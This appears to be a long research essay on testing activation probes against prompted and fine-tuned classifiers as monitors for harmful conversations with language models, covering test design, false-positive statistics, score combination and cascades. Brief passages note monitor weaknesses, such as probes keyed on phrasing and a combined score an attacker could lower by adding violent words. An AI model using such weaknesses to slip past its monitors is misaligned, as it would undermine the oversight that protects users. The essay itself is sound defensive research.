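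McKenzie and colleagues describe their probes as comparable to medium-sized language models while using about a millionth of the compute. This is a good reason to replace a medium-sized monitor with a probe, but it doesn't show that the probe is the best monitor available, and the prompted 70B model performed better. The comparison with medium-sized models also depends on the metric. The probes had a higher mean AUROC than the prompted Llama-3.1-8B but caught fewer cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

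The difference in money can also be small even when the ratio between two costs is huge. The service in the earlier example has a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. If each conversation is 500 tokens long, rereading them all with Llama-3.3-70B would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. On accelerators that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second and cost $3 an hour, that comes to about $150 a day, while the probe's own computation costs almost nothing. At the catch rates from the high-stakes study, spending the extra money would catch 12 more harmful conversations a day, at about $12 each.

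Each monitor would also raise about 10,000 false alarms a day at that threshold. If a person spent one minute on each alarm, the review would take 167 hours a day and cost far more than running either monitor. If the probe's catch rate were good enough, an operator could run the 70B model at a higher threshold, catch as many harmful conversations as the probe does, and have fewer false alarms to review.

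## Designing a test that could show the probe is better

Most of the comparisons so far don't settle whether the probe is better, because the baseline was too small, poorly tuned or had too few labels. A researcher can avoid these problems by planning the test before training anything. The steps below are in the order the decisions come up, because some mistakes can't be fixed later.

### Writing down the claim and what would refute it

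A testable claim names the baseline, the label budget, the metric and the margin. An example is the claim that, with the same 500 labels, on new sources, and with thresholds that flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe catches at least five percentage points more harmful conversations than the fine-tuned policy. The researcher also writes down which results would count against the claim. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below five points, the claim has failed. If the interval includes five, the test was too small to show whether the claim is true.

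Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, did this for a different comparison, between small language models fine-tuned with LoRA on one person's emails and a classifier that uses only word and character counts. Before any fine-tuning, Lucca registered five predictions and a script to decide whether each held. One was that the 4B model would beat the classifier by at least three points at sorting emails by type, at every label budget from 300 up. It led by 3.3 points with all 587 labels but only 2.6 with 400, so the prediction failed. Without the registration, Lucca could easily have reported only the 3.3-point lead.

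The test set was too small to measure the margin reliably, though. It had 135 emails, so each email counted for 0.74 points of accuracy, and the 95% interval around the simple classifier's accuracy was about 15 points wide. Detecting a three-point difference requires a much larger test set.

### Splitting the data by source

Suppose an attacker's template appears in 50 prompts, each with a different harmful request. If a random split puts 40 of them in the training set and 10 in the test set, a classifier can catch the 10 by recognising the template. The versions of each attack should therefore stay on the same side of the split, and the messages from each conversation should too.

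The overlap between training and test data can be large. Kramár and colleagues placed 2,147 attacks inside long stretches of code, but 1,711 of them matched requests in the short training data, so they excluded those and kept the other 436. Leaving the matches in might have helped a fine-tuned baseline more than a linear probe, since a larger model can memorise more.

It can be unclear which items belong together. Lucca's 722 emails formed 649 threads when grouped by the dataset's thread field, but 698 when grouped by sender and subject. The final split kept threads together under both definitions.

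### The same labels, at several budgets

All the methods need the same labels, but comparing them at only one number of labels can still mislead, because the ranking can change as labels are added. With 50 labelled emails, Lucca's simple classifier sorted 68% of the test emails correctly and the fine-tuned 0.8B model sorted 49%. With 300, the fine-tuned model led 78% to 73%, and with all 587 the two were almost level. Plotting each method's score against the number of labels shows these changes.

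*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares a linear probe with a LoRA classifier trained on the same 500 labelled pairs of responses. The classifier did worse than the probe in two of three settings. The experiment used one training-set size and a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, so fine-tuning might have caught up with more labels or a larger model.

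It helps if each larger training set contains the smaller ones, because any change in the score then comes from the added labels. The researcher should then repeat the series with different random draws. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* used eight draws at each size. In the same study, probes of the same kind trained on data from the evaluation sources reached a cross-validated AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts. A probe that scores 0.75 with synthetic data therefore lacks suitable training data and has not reached the limit of what such a probe can do.

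### Equal tuning, without the test set

The probe can also be the neglected method in a comparison. On a group of public datasets, a linear probe trained by Kramár and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier work, also a linear method on the same model, had 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times more parameters. Comparing their linear probe with a language model would have revealed little about linear probes in general.

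The best measure of tuning effort is the number of settings tried, for example 20 combinations of layer and pooling for the probe and 20 combinations of learning rate and LoRA rank for the fine-tuned model. Equal compute would be a poor standard because the probe would get thousands of attempts for each fine-tuning run. If even 20 fine-tuning runs are too many, the researcher can try fewer settings for both.

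As with prompts, the researcher should make all these choices, including the threshold, on development data. For one design that Kramár and colleagues trained from 100 random seeds, the seed with the lowest validation error had a test error of 4.5%. The best seed on the test set had 2.2%, so choosing by test score would have halved the reported error. McKenzie and colleagues used an attention probe for their later experiments because it had done best on development data, even though another design scored slightly higher on the test sets.

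Kramár and colleagues also made their development data differ from the test data. They chose thresholds using ordinary short prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on ordinary prompts that were all about coding.

### Testing on new sources

The number of new sources a test needs depends on the property being probed. The *Coverage* study trained probes on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested them on the other kinds. The median AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for whether a reply followed the user's instruction. On real conversations, these figures fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. So a good result on one new source is decent evidence that a high-stakes probe will work on another, but weak evidence for an instruction-following probe. If several sources are available, the researcher can hold out one source at a time, train every method on the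 rest and report each result separately.

The new sources should include harmless text as well as attacks. One of the probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 16.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 20.8% of the harmless ones in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. A badly placed threshold probably doesn't fully explain this, because the probe flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

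### A baseline that only counts words

Every comparison should include a simple text classifier. A common choice is a linear classifier trained on TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted so that words that are rare in the collection count more. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the test can't show that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

McKenzie and colleagues found that a word-count classifier labeled 88.9% of their synthetic training messages correctly. Words like "crisis" indicated high stakes, and words like "minor" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. But a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same messages did far worse than the attention probe on the real test data, which is good evidence that the probe had learned more than word frequencies. Single words could still cause it to make errors. The probe flagged a harmless message about leaving through an emergency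 exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency".

In *False Sense of Security*, a classifier that counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95% accuracy, close to the probes' 98% or more. Similar scores don't prove that the two methods use the same cues, so the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the phrasing, which turned "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests, depending on the model and the data. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so the probes had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful requests.

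Researchers can also design the test so that some shortcuts don't work. Most of the harmful-reply data in the *Coverage* study pairs a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, so a classifier that recognises only the topic scores at chance. Tests for deception need further precautions, because the transcript may contain text that reveals the answer.

Sometimes the simple classifier is the best choice. On three yes-or-no questions that determined what an email assistant would do, Lucca's simple classifier averaged 93.1% accuracy, while the two fine-tuned models averaged 90.4% and 89.9%. It took under a millisecond per question, compared with 306 and 1,681 milliseconds for the fine-tuned models.

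### Several seeds

A monitor's score varies for two reasons. Another random seed would produce a slightly different monitor, and another sample of test conversations would give the same monitor a different score. The error bars in the Gemini study make sense individually, but each reflects only one kind of variation, a different one for probes than for prompted models. For a probe, they show how the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 seeds and chose the best on validation data. For a prompted model, which the researchers ran once without randomness, they show the uncertainty from the finite test set.

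A direct comparison should account for uncertainty from the finite test set for every method, and for training randomness for every trained method. Five seeds, each with its own draw of the training examples, would be a reasonable minimum. The researcher should report the spread across seeds and the test result for the seed that performs best on development data.

### Three faults in the labels

Labels written by a language model favour monitors that make the same mistakes as that model. Suppose a model labels 1,000 conversations and gets 100 wrong, and two monitors also get 100 wrong each, so both are 90% accurate. Monitor A comes from the same model family as the labeller and shares 60 of its errors. Monitor B shares only 10, the number expected by chance. On a yes-or-no question, a monitor that shares the labeller's error matches the label and counts as correct. Monitor A therefore disagrees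 with the labels on 80 conversations and scores 92%, while monitor B disagrees on 180 and scores 82%.

Studies of language models as judges suggest that such shared errors are common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores judges gave other models and how similar those models were to the judge. The relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from their own company or family.

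Choosing a different kind of labeller may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and models built specifically for making decisions. A vote among many judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for correlated measurements then gives

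effective number of judges = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

which matches their estimate. Ignoring this dependence made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of their comparisons where the full analysis found no significant difference.

The best remedy is to have people label a random part of the test set, then check whether the monitors still rank in the same order. For two of its concepts, the *Coverage* study required two language-model judges to agree with the intended label and checked 30% to 40% of those examples by hand.

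However, requiring agreement removes ambiguous cases, which makes the test easier. If a monitor is right on 95% of 700 clear conversations and 65% of 300 ambiguous ones, its accuracy is 86% on the full set and 95% after filtering. Filtering can also change which method ranks higher, if one handles ambiguity better. McKenzie and colleagues, who filtered their test data, note that their probes did worse on datasets where human raters disagreed more. It is better to keep the ambiguous cases, have several people label them, and report the results on them separately.

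A test set that is half harmful and half harmless has a different problem. The share of correct flags in deployment is

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where π is the share of harmful conversations. With this formula, a researcher can convert results from a balanced test to a realistic rate of harm, but only with an accurate FPR for ordinary traffic. Balanced sets often contain too few harmless examples for that, and the ones they have may be unusually easy or hard. One of the test sets McKenzie and colleagues used, of dialogues between doctors and patients, has 86 examples, so only 43 are low-stakes. One false alarm is already 2.3%.

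Ordinary traffic can supply the missing negatives with little labelling. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains one on average. The researcher can treat the whole sample as harmless and have people check only the flagged conversations.

### How many negatives a threshold needs

If a monitor flags 5 of 500 harmless conversations, its measured false-positive rate is 1%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. On a million harmless conversations a day, that could mean anywhere from 3,000 to 23,000 false alarms. With 100 flags out of 10,000, the interval is only 0.8% to 1.2%.

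| Harmless conversations | Flagged | Measured rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 812 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.03% to 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The row with 812 conversations is the result for prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro on very long harmless prompts. Relative precision depends mainly on the number of flags, so measuring a 0.1% rate as precisely as a 1% rate takes ten times as many harmless conversations.

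This uncertainty can bias a comparison, because each monitor has its own threshold. With 500 negatives, a probe and a fine-tuned classifier could both have a measured false positive rate of 1% while their true rates were 2% and 0.5%. The probe might then catch more attacks just because its threshold was looser. The false positive rate at a given threshold can also change between datasets. In the test by Guan and colleagues, thresholds set for a 1% rate gave 3.9% for the probe and 0.2% for the fine-tuned model.

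The researcher should therefore set each threshold on one collection of harmless conversations, then measure the false positive rate again on another collection without changing the threshold. If the two monitors' false positive rates differ noticeably on the second collection, their catch rates are not comparable.

### Comparing two monitors on the same conversations

Suppose the thresholds are sound, and both monitors score the same 200 harmful conversations. The numbers here are invented:

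| | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe catches | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Probe misses | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

The probe catches 60% and the fine-tuned classifier 52%. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, one could treat the results as two separate samples of 200. The overall catch rate is 56%, so the standard error of the difference is

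√(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.050

The observed difference of 0.08 is 1.6 standard errors. If the two monitors were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11), which most researchers would not call significant.

This calculation ignores that both monitors scored the same conversations. They both caught or both missed 156 of the 200 attacks, and those results don't favour either monitor. In the other 44, only one monitor caught the attack. If the monitors were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that caught it, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would have a probability of about 0.02. This is McNemar's test. It requires each monitor's decision on every conversation, so readers can't run it when a paper publishes only the two catch rates.

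A p-value of 0.02 is fairly good evidence that this probe, at this threshold, catches more attacks of this kind than this classifier, but it doesn't show that the advantage is large. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 14 percentage points, so the claim that the advantage is at least five points would still be undecided.

The result also depends on the 200 conversations being independent. If they were really 100 attacks, each in two nearly identical versions, the informative split would be 15 to 7 and p would rise to about 0.13. The test doesn't account for randomness in training, so another seed could reverse the result. A researcher who tried ten probes and reported only the best should also trust the result less. If all ten were truly equal to the baseline and the tests were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.02 about 18% of the time.

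The same method gives a rough sample size. If the monitors disagree on 22% of harmful conversations, as they do here, a test needs about 270 harmful conversations for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight points. It needs about 1,900 for the same chance of detecting a three-point difference.

Even a large and careful test on fixed data doesn't settle how a monitor would perform against people who adapt to it.

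### A checklist for published comparisons

A reader can use these questions to judge a claim that a probe beats a prompted or fine-tuned classifier.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers state the claim and its margin before seeing the results? | They may have picked the most favourable metric or label budget. |
| Did they keep related conversations on the same side of the split? | Any trained method's score may reflect memorised templates. |
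| Did the probe and the fine-tuned baseline get the same labels? | The labels may explain the gap. |
| Did they compare several label budgets? | The ranking may hold only at the one they tested. |
| Did they tune each method about equally, without the test set? | The loser may just be badly tuned, or the winner's score inflated. |
| Did they test on sources absent from training? | The result may not carry over to deployment. |
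| Did the probe beat a word-count classifier? | The test can't show that activations add anything. |
| Did people check the labels, including ambiguous cases? | The labels may favour one model family, and the test may be too easy. |
| Did they measure false positives on thousands of ordinary conversations? | The two monitors may have different true false-positive rates. |
| Did they report several seeds and a paired test? | The lead may be due to chance. |

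## When a weaker probe still adds value

A probe that performs worse than a language model may still be worth running alongside it. In the invented comparison of 200 attacks above, the classifier was the weaker monitor, but it caught 14 attacks that the probe missed. A weaker probe could likewise catch attacks that a stronger classifier misses.

The probe's added value is the improvement of a system with the probe over the best system of equal cost without it. The argument for adding a weak probe needs three premises:

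- The probe makes some of its errors on different conversations from the baseline.
- Some rule for combining the two scores turns this difference into more catches at the same false-positive rate.
- The gain is larger than what the operator could have bought with the same money.

Different errors are the easiest of these to demonstrate, but they don't guarantee a gain.

### Do the errors differ?

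Almost any two imperfect monitors make some different errors. Even two copies of the same classifier, trained from different random seeds, will disagree about borderline conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) suggests that its probes capture signals complementary to those of text classifiers, which would be a better reason to combine a probe with a text classifier than chance disagreement.

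Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, tested whether different errors predict a gain. They trained 12 text classifiers (three seeds of each of four models) to tell whether Reddit posts were about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal ideation. For each pair of classifiers and each category, they used validation data to compute

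complementarity = 1 − (posts both classify correctly) / (posts at least one classifies correctly)

They then measured how much combining the pair improved results on the test set. This gain correlated with complementarity for suicidal ideation (0.68) and depression (0.50), but not for anxiety.

The result is probably mixed because the measure ignores confidence. When two monitors disagree, the average of their scores follows the more confident one, so averaging corrects an error only if the correct monitor is also more confident.

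*B-CARE* (2026) compares two ways of ranking a model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong when the model identifies a text's stance. One is a new method, and the other is predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. When each method picked 20% of the answers for review, the two found partly different errors, but combining their scores with equal weight didn't consistently improve the ranking. The paper also notes that the combined errors from both review sets don't represent what reviewing only 20% of the answers would find.

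### The mathematics of combining two scores

A simple model shows when a weaker score helps. Suppose both monitors' scores follow normal distributions, scaled so that the standard deviation is 1 among harmless conversations and also among harmful ones. The average harmful conversation scores d₁ higher than the average harmless one on the baseline, and d₂ higher on the probe. These differences are the monitors' separations. With Φ as the normal distribution function,

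AUROC = Φ( d / √2 )

TPR at 1% FPR = Φ( d − 2.326 )

A baseline with d₁ = 2 has an AUROC of 0.921 and catches 37% of harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe with d₂ = 1 has an AUROC of 0.760 and catches 9%.

The gain from combining the two monitors depends on r, the correlation between their scores within each class. A researcher should measure r separately for harmful conversations and for harmless ones, because on a mixed test set the scores can be correlated just because both monitors tend to score harmful conversations higher. With these two separations and equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, the overall correlation would be 0.32 even if r were zero.

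If r is the same in both classes, the best weighted sum of the scores has a separation D, where

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2·r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

The baseline's weight is proportional to d₁ − r·d₂ and the probe's to d₂ − r·d₁. For normal scores, these weights give the highest true-positive rate at every false-positive rate. *Linear Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers* (Su and Liu, 1993) gives this result for a more general case. The table shows results for d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, with the baseline's weight set to 1.

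| Correlation r | Best weight on the probe | AUROC, best sum | TPR at 1% FPR, best sum | AUROC, plain average | TPR at 1% FPR, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.943 | 46% | 0.933 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.930 | 41% | 0.915 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.921 | 37% | 0.890 | 28% |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.943 | 46% | 0.868 | 23% |

With no correlation, the weak probe raises the catch rate from 37% to 46%. A correlation of 0.2 removes more than half of this gain, and a correlation of 0.5 removes all of it. At 0.2, the plain average also does worse than the baseline alone, because it gives the probe three times the weight it should have.

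Rearranging the formula shows why:

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²)

If the probe were only a noisy copy of the baseline, its separation would be r·d₁. The combination can gain only from the difference between this value and the probe's actual separation, d₂. When d₂ = r·d₁, the probe adds nothing, even if its AUROC is well above chance.

Above that correlation, the probe's best weight is negative. Suppose violent words raise both the probe's and the baseline's scores, in novels as well as in threats, and the probe detects little else. Subtracting part of the probe's score then removes some of the baseline's false alarms on novels. But I would be cautious about relying on this in a deployed monitor, because an attacker could lower the combined score by adding violent words.

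Medical researchers have studied the same problem because they often combine blood markers to detect a disease. *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance* (Bansal and Pepe, 2011) found surprisingly small gains from adding an uncorrelated marker to one like CA-125, which detects about 18% of ovarian cancers two years before symptoms at a 5% false-positive rate. Adding a marker with an AUROC of 0.6 would raise the detection rate from 18.3% to 20.6%, and adding one as good as CA-125 would raise it only to 27.6%.

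Results on real patients can be worse. Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building multi-marker algorithms for disease prediction*, started from a study in which 27 additional markers had failed to improve much on CA-125, although many were good predictors on their own. They showed that a marker positively correlated with the existing one is unlikely to help much, while a negatively correlated one can always help. A probe and a language model that process the same conversation will probably have positively correlated scores, especially if the probe reads the model's activations at the token where it answers. Tillman and Mossing combined two such scores and found almost no gain.

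### A bad rule can waste a good second score

The simplest rule is to flag a conversation if either monitor flags it. Suppose the baseline and probe from the example are uncorrelated, and each has its threshold at a 1% false-positive rate. The baseline catches 37% of harmful conversations, and the probe adds another 6%, for a total of 43%. But the system now flags almost 2% of harmless conversations. At that false-positive rate, the baseline alone would catch 48%.

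To keep the total at 1%, the operator could set each monitor's rate to 0.5%. The system would then catch 32%, less than the baseline does alone. A weighted sum of the same two scores catches 46%, because it can flag a conversation that scores moderately high on both monitors.

The best rule in general is to rank conversations by the probability of harm given both scores. McIntosh and Pepe proved this for medical tests in *Combining several screening tests*. In the normal model above, a logistic regression on the two scores estimates this probability:

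log-odds of harm = a + w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the baseline and the probe. Fitting the weights matters because a weak classifier can make the combination perform worse. McKenzie and colleagues found that many combinations of a probe and a language model outperformed either one alone, but that combining the probe with a prompted Gemma-3-1B did much worse than using the probe alone.

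The normal model can also understate a probe's value. Suppose 5% of attacks use a cipher, and a probe scores all of these above every harmless conversation but does no better than chance on other attacks. Its AUROC is only 0.525. If the scores were normal and uncorrelated, a probe this weak would raise the baseline's catch rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. But a rule that flags only the probe's highest scores would catch every ciphered attack without adding false alarms. If the baseline misses all of these attacks, the rule raises the catch rate by five percentage points. This is a reason to check whether the attacks that only the probe catches have something in common.

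### A control of equal cost

If a prompted classifier combined with a probe catches more attacks than the classifier alone, the activations could contain information missing from the classifier's score, or adding any second score could help. The right control replaces the probe with a different second score that takes the same amount of compute, such as one from another prompt, another seed or a small text classifier.

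In the normal model, adding a second prompt with the same separation as the baseline (d = 2) and a correlation of 0.8 with it would raise the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.932 and the TPR at 1% FPR from 37% to 41%. The weak probe with a correlation of 0.2 gives almost exactly the same gain. Without this control, a researcher could easily credit the activations with an improvement that adding a reworded prompt would also have produced.

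Combining text classifiers can also improve performance. The best combination that Boulila and colleagues selected on validation data used three classifiers and had a macro-F1 (the average F1 across categories) of 0.844, 0.021 above the best single classifier. But 71% of this gain came from the smallest category, which had only 75 test posts. The gain averaged 0.008 over the three larger categories. Someone who reports a similar gain from adding a probe needs to show that adding another text classifier wouldn't have produced the same gain.

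The comparison needs labelled conversations that none of the monitors trained on, split into three parts. The procedure is then:

1. Compute the scores of the baseline, the probe and each control on every conversation.
2. On one part, fit the weights for the baseline with the probe, and separately for the baseline with each control.
3. On another part, set each combination's threshold to the same false-positive rate, and do the same for the baseline alone.
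4. On the last part, count the catches, check the false-positive rates and run a paired test between the baseline with the probe and the baseline with each control.

Fitting the weights on the probe's training data would make the probe look more reliable than it is. The high-stakes probes did much better on synthetic conversations than on real ones, so weights fitted on synthetic data would probably favour them too much. Fitting the weights also requires enough data. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, a medical study, reports that the best weights vary widely when samples are small.

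If the baseline is a prompted model and the probe was trained on 500 labels, a gain from adding the probe may come from the labels rather than the activations. A small text classifier trained on the same 500 labels controls for this. A second prompt does not, because it isn't trained on the labels.

### What the same money would buy

A probe on the policy's own activations takes almost no extra compute to run, so it is hard to find a control that uses equal compute. Among the possible controls, only a classifier that counts words uses about as little. A second prompt uses far more, even if the operator appends it to the policy's cached context. If the probe adds more than a second prompt does, it is therefore clearly the better choice. If it adds less, it may still be worth having because it uses so little compute, but the researcher shouldn't claim that it detects something text monitors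 can't.

The operator also has to count the work of maintaining the probe, including retesting it whenever the policy changes. If accuracy matters more than compute, the operator should test a better single monitor as an alternative, such as the retrained last layer from Anthropic's work on representation re-use.

Even a modest gain can prevent many false alarms. With a correlation of 0.2, the operator in the example could keep the baseline's 37% catch rate and lower the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.78%. In a service with a million conversations a day, that would remove about 2,200 false alarms. At one minute per review, it would save about 37 hours of work a day. That time could easily be worth more than the compute for either monitor.

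### Adding a new method to the toolkit

Another test of added value is whether a new method helps someone who already has several good ones to choose from. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) designed such a test, which they called the "quiver of arrows", and applied it to probes that read the output of a sparse autoencoder. Tillman and Mossing also tested probes of this kind. The hope was that the few non-zero entries in the autoencoder's output would correspond to meaningful concepts and make probes easier to train.

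"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" uses 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, it trains five ordinary kinds of probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, including logistic regression and small neural networks, then selects the probe with the best validation AUROC and records its test AUROC. It then repeats the selection with autoencoder probes included. The change in test AUROC is the value of having the autoencoder probes available.

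With plenty of balanced training data, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding autoencoder probes as an option slightly lowered the average test AUROC. A new option can make results worse because a lucky validation score may lead the researcher to choose it over a better method. Picking the best test score for each task would have hidden this, since an extra option can never lower the best available score.

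The researchers expected autoencoder probes to be more useful when training was difficult. They tested 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples and 19 class balances from 5% to 95% positive. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement at any of these settings, even though the selection rule chose them for up to 40 tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, also found that autoencoder probes were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent.

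Autoencoder probes lost much of their apparent advantage when the baselines could also use every token in a text. With access to all the tokens, the autoencoder probes beat baselines that read only the last token on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines attention pooling and, for both methods, chose between pooled and last-token probes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once the researchers had found a strong baseline.

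A commenter on that post objected that the experiment used the same layer for every task. A concept might correspond to a few autoencoder entries at one layer but not at another. An ordinary probe can still work at a poor layer by combining many weak signals, but an autoencoder probe restricted to a few entries can't. The commenter proposed trying every method at a range of layers. Someone replied that this could matter in principle but probably wouldn't make a big difference. The objection seems reasonable to me, especially since the researchers picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there.

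The same test would work for a probe and a set of language-model classifiers if the options included pairs of monitors. Kantamneni and colleagues chose a single method for each task, so their test would miss a probe that never wins alone but improves a weighted sum of scores. The options without the probe need pairs too, because otherwise the general benefit of combining scores would be attributed to the probe.

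### Filtering traffic or helping an auditor

The value of a weak probe also depends on its place in a cascade, where a monitor that uses little compute scores everything and passes selected cases to one that uses more. Heimersheim, who co-wrote the study of probes trained on a handful of positive examples, distinguishes two uses. A first-stage probe filters all the traffic, so it should need little compute and miss very few of the cases it is meant to catch. A second-stage probe scores only the cases passed on, to help a language model audit them. He thinks people tend to consider only the first use.

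A probe that is useful to an auditor can still be a poor filter. To send the auditor 95% of harmful conversations, the probe with a separation of 1 would also have to send 74% of harmless ones, so it would save only about a quarter of the auditor's compute. A probe with a separation of 2 would have to send 36% of harmless ones. The auditor can't catch any harmful conversation that the filter drops.

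Correlation between the probe and the auditor is also less of a problem when the probe is a filter. If their scores are highly correlated, the harmful conversations that the filter drops are mostly ones the auditor would have missed anyway, so the cascade performs almost as well as the auditor alone and uses less compute. A probe whose score is combined with the auditor's, however, has to add information that the auditor's score lacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses probes in both ways in its final system: one screens all traffic, and the second stage combines another probe score with a text classifier's.

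Heimersheim recommends evaluating a probe used as a filter by its true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, and a probe that assists an auditor by how much its output improves the auditor's performance. That output could be a score for how deceptive each sentence seems. The equal-cost control applies here too, so a second group of audits could use sentence scores from a small text classifier. The test cases should be conversations that the filter has sent to the auditor, because the auditor will see no others.

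Giving an auditor the probe's scores could also make its judgments worse. Heimersheim warns that the auditor might rely on the scores too heavily, or count the same evidence twice if a similar probe had already selected the conversation. He suggests training the auditor to allow for this, or showing it only which sentences score above or below the conversation's average. That would point the auditor to specific sentences without repeating the overall score.

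## What happened when probes were combined with other classifiers

An operator can merge the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier, or use the probe to choose which conversations to send to the classifier. The combined systems that researchers have built usually detect more than the probe alone, and many use far less compute than running the classifier on every conversation. Whether the results show that these gains come from reading activations depends on what the researchers compared each system with.

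### Four designs

| Design | What the classifier sees | How the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Every conversation | By the mean of the two scores |
| Learned combination | Every conversation | By a weighted sum, with weights fitted on labelled data |
| Cascade that forwards high scores | Conversations the probe scores above a threshold | By the classifier's score or a combination, while the rest count as harmless |
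| Cascade that forwards uncertain scores | Conversations the probe scores between two thresholds | By the classifier's score or a combination, while the probe decides the rest |

Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores needs no labels, but it works well only if the scores are on a similar scale. If the classifier's logits run from −10 to 10 and the probe's from −2 to 2, the classifier mostly determines the average. A learned combination, such as a logistic regression on the two scores, corrects for this. With either design, the classifier must process every conversation, so the probe doesn't save any compute.

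Forwarding only high-scoring conversations to the classifier suits a service where harm is rare, because most conversations score low and aren't forwarded. It also means the probe can't flag a conversation unless the classifier checks it. If a cascade instead forwards conversations with uncertain scores, the probe flags the highest-scoring ones by itself. This saves little extra compute, since few conversations score that high. It reduces errors only if the probe is more reliable than the classifier on those conversations, and the classifier can't correct any false alarms among them.

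### What a cascade costs

In their work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues compute the cost of a two-stage system as

total cost = C₁ + f · C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each stage on everything, and f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage forwards. Harmful traffic is left out because there is so little of it. A probe that costs 0.1% of the policy's compute and forwards 5% of traffic to a full-size classifier gives

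0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%

Almost all of this is the second stage, so to save more, the operator has to forward less.

A first stage that costs more to run can still be worth using if it forwards fewer harmless conversations. The table uses the study's cost figures to show how selective each first stage would have to be to match the probe's total cost of 5.1%.

| First stage | Its own cost | Share it can forward |
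|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.1% | 5% |
| Smallest separate classifier | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Next-smallest classifier | 2% | 3.1% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 0.85% |

A cascade also delays some answers, but only for the conversations it forwards.

### The probe as a filter

Cunningham and colleagues tested this design on their bioweapons prompts. The second stage was always the fully fine-tuned policy, which was their strongest classifier and used the most compute. For the first stage, they tried probes, partly retrained policies and the smaller fine-tuned models. They varied the share of prompts that each first stage forwarded to the second, and plotted log-space AUROC against total compute.

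The moving-average probe and the single retrained layer were the best first stages. Either one cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. The retrained layer generally gave better results, but the probe was the best first stage when total compute was below 5% of the full classifier's. The saving might be larger on a real service, since the first stage would probably forward a smaller share of ordinary traffic than of these harmful-looking test prompts.

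This study partly controls for cost, because it also tested smaller text classifiers as filters. The probes and the retrained layer outperformed them across the range of costs. This is good evidence that, at least for these models, a probe is a better filter than a small text classifier that costs the same. The small classifiers might have done better with longer training.

In some settings, the two-stage system did slightly better than the full classifier alone, even though the classifier made the final decision without using the first stage's score. This can happen when the two stages make different errors. Suppose the full classifier alone wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts and catches 80 of 100 harmful ones. The probe then clears the half of the traffic it scores lowest, including 30 harmless prompts the classifier would have flagged but only one harmful prompt it would have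 caught. That leaves 70 false alarms and 79 harmful prompts caught. The operator can now lower the classifier's threshold until there are 100 false alarms again, and the system will probably catch more than 80 harmful prompts.

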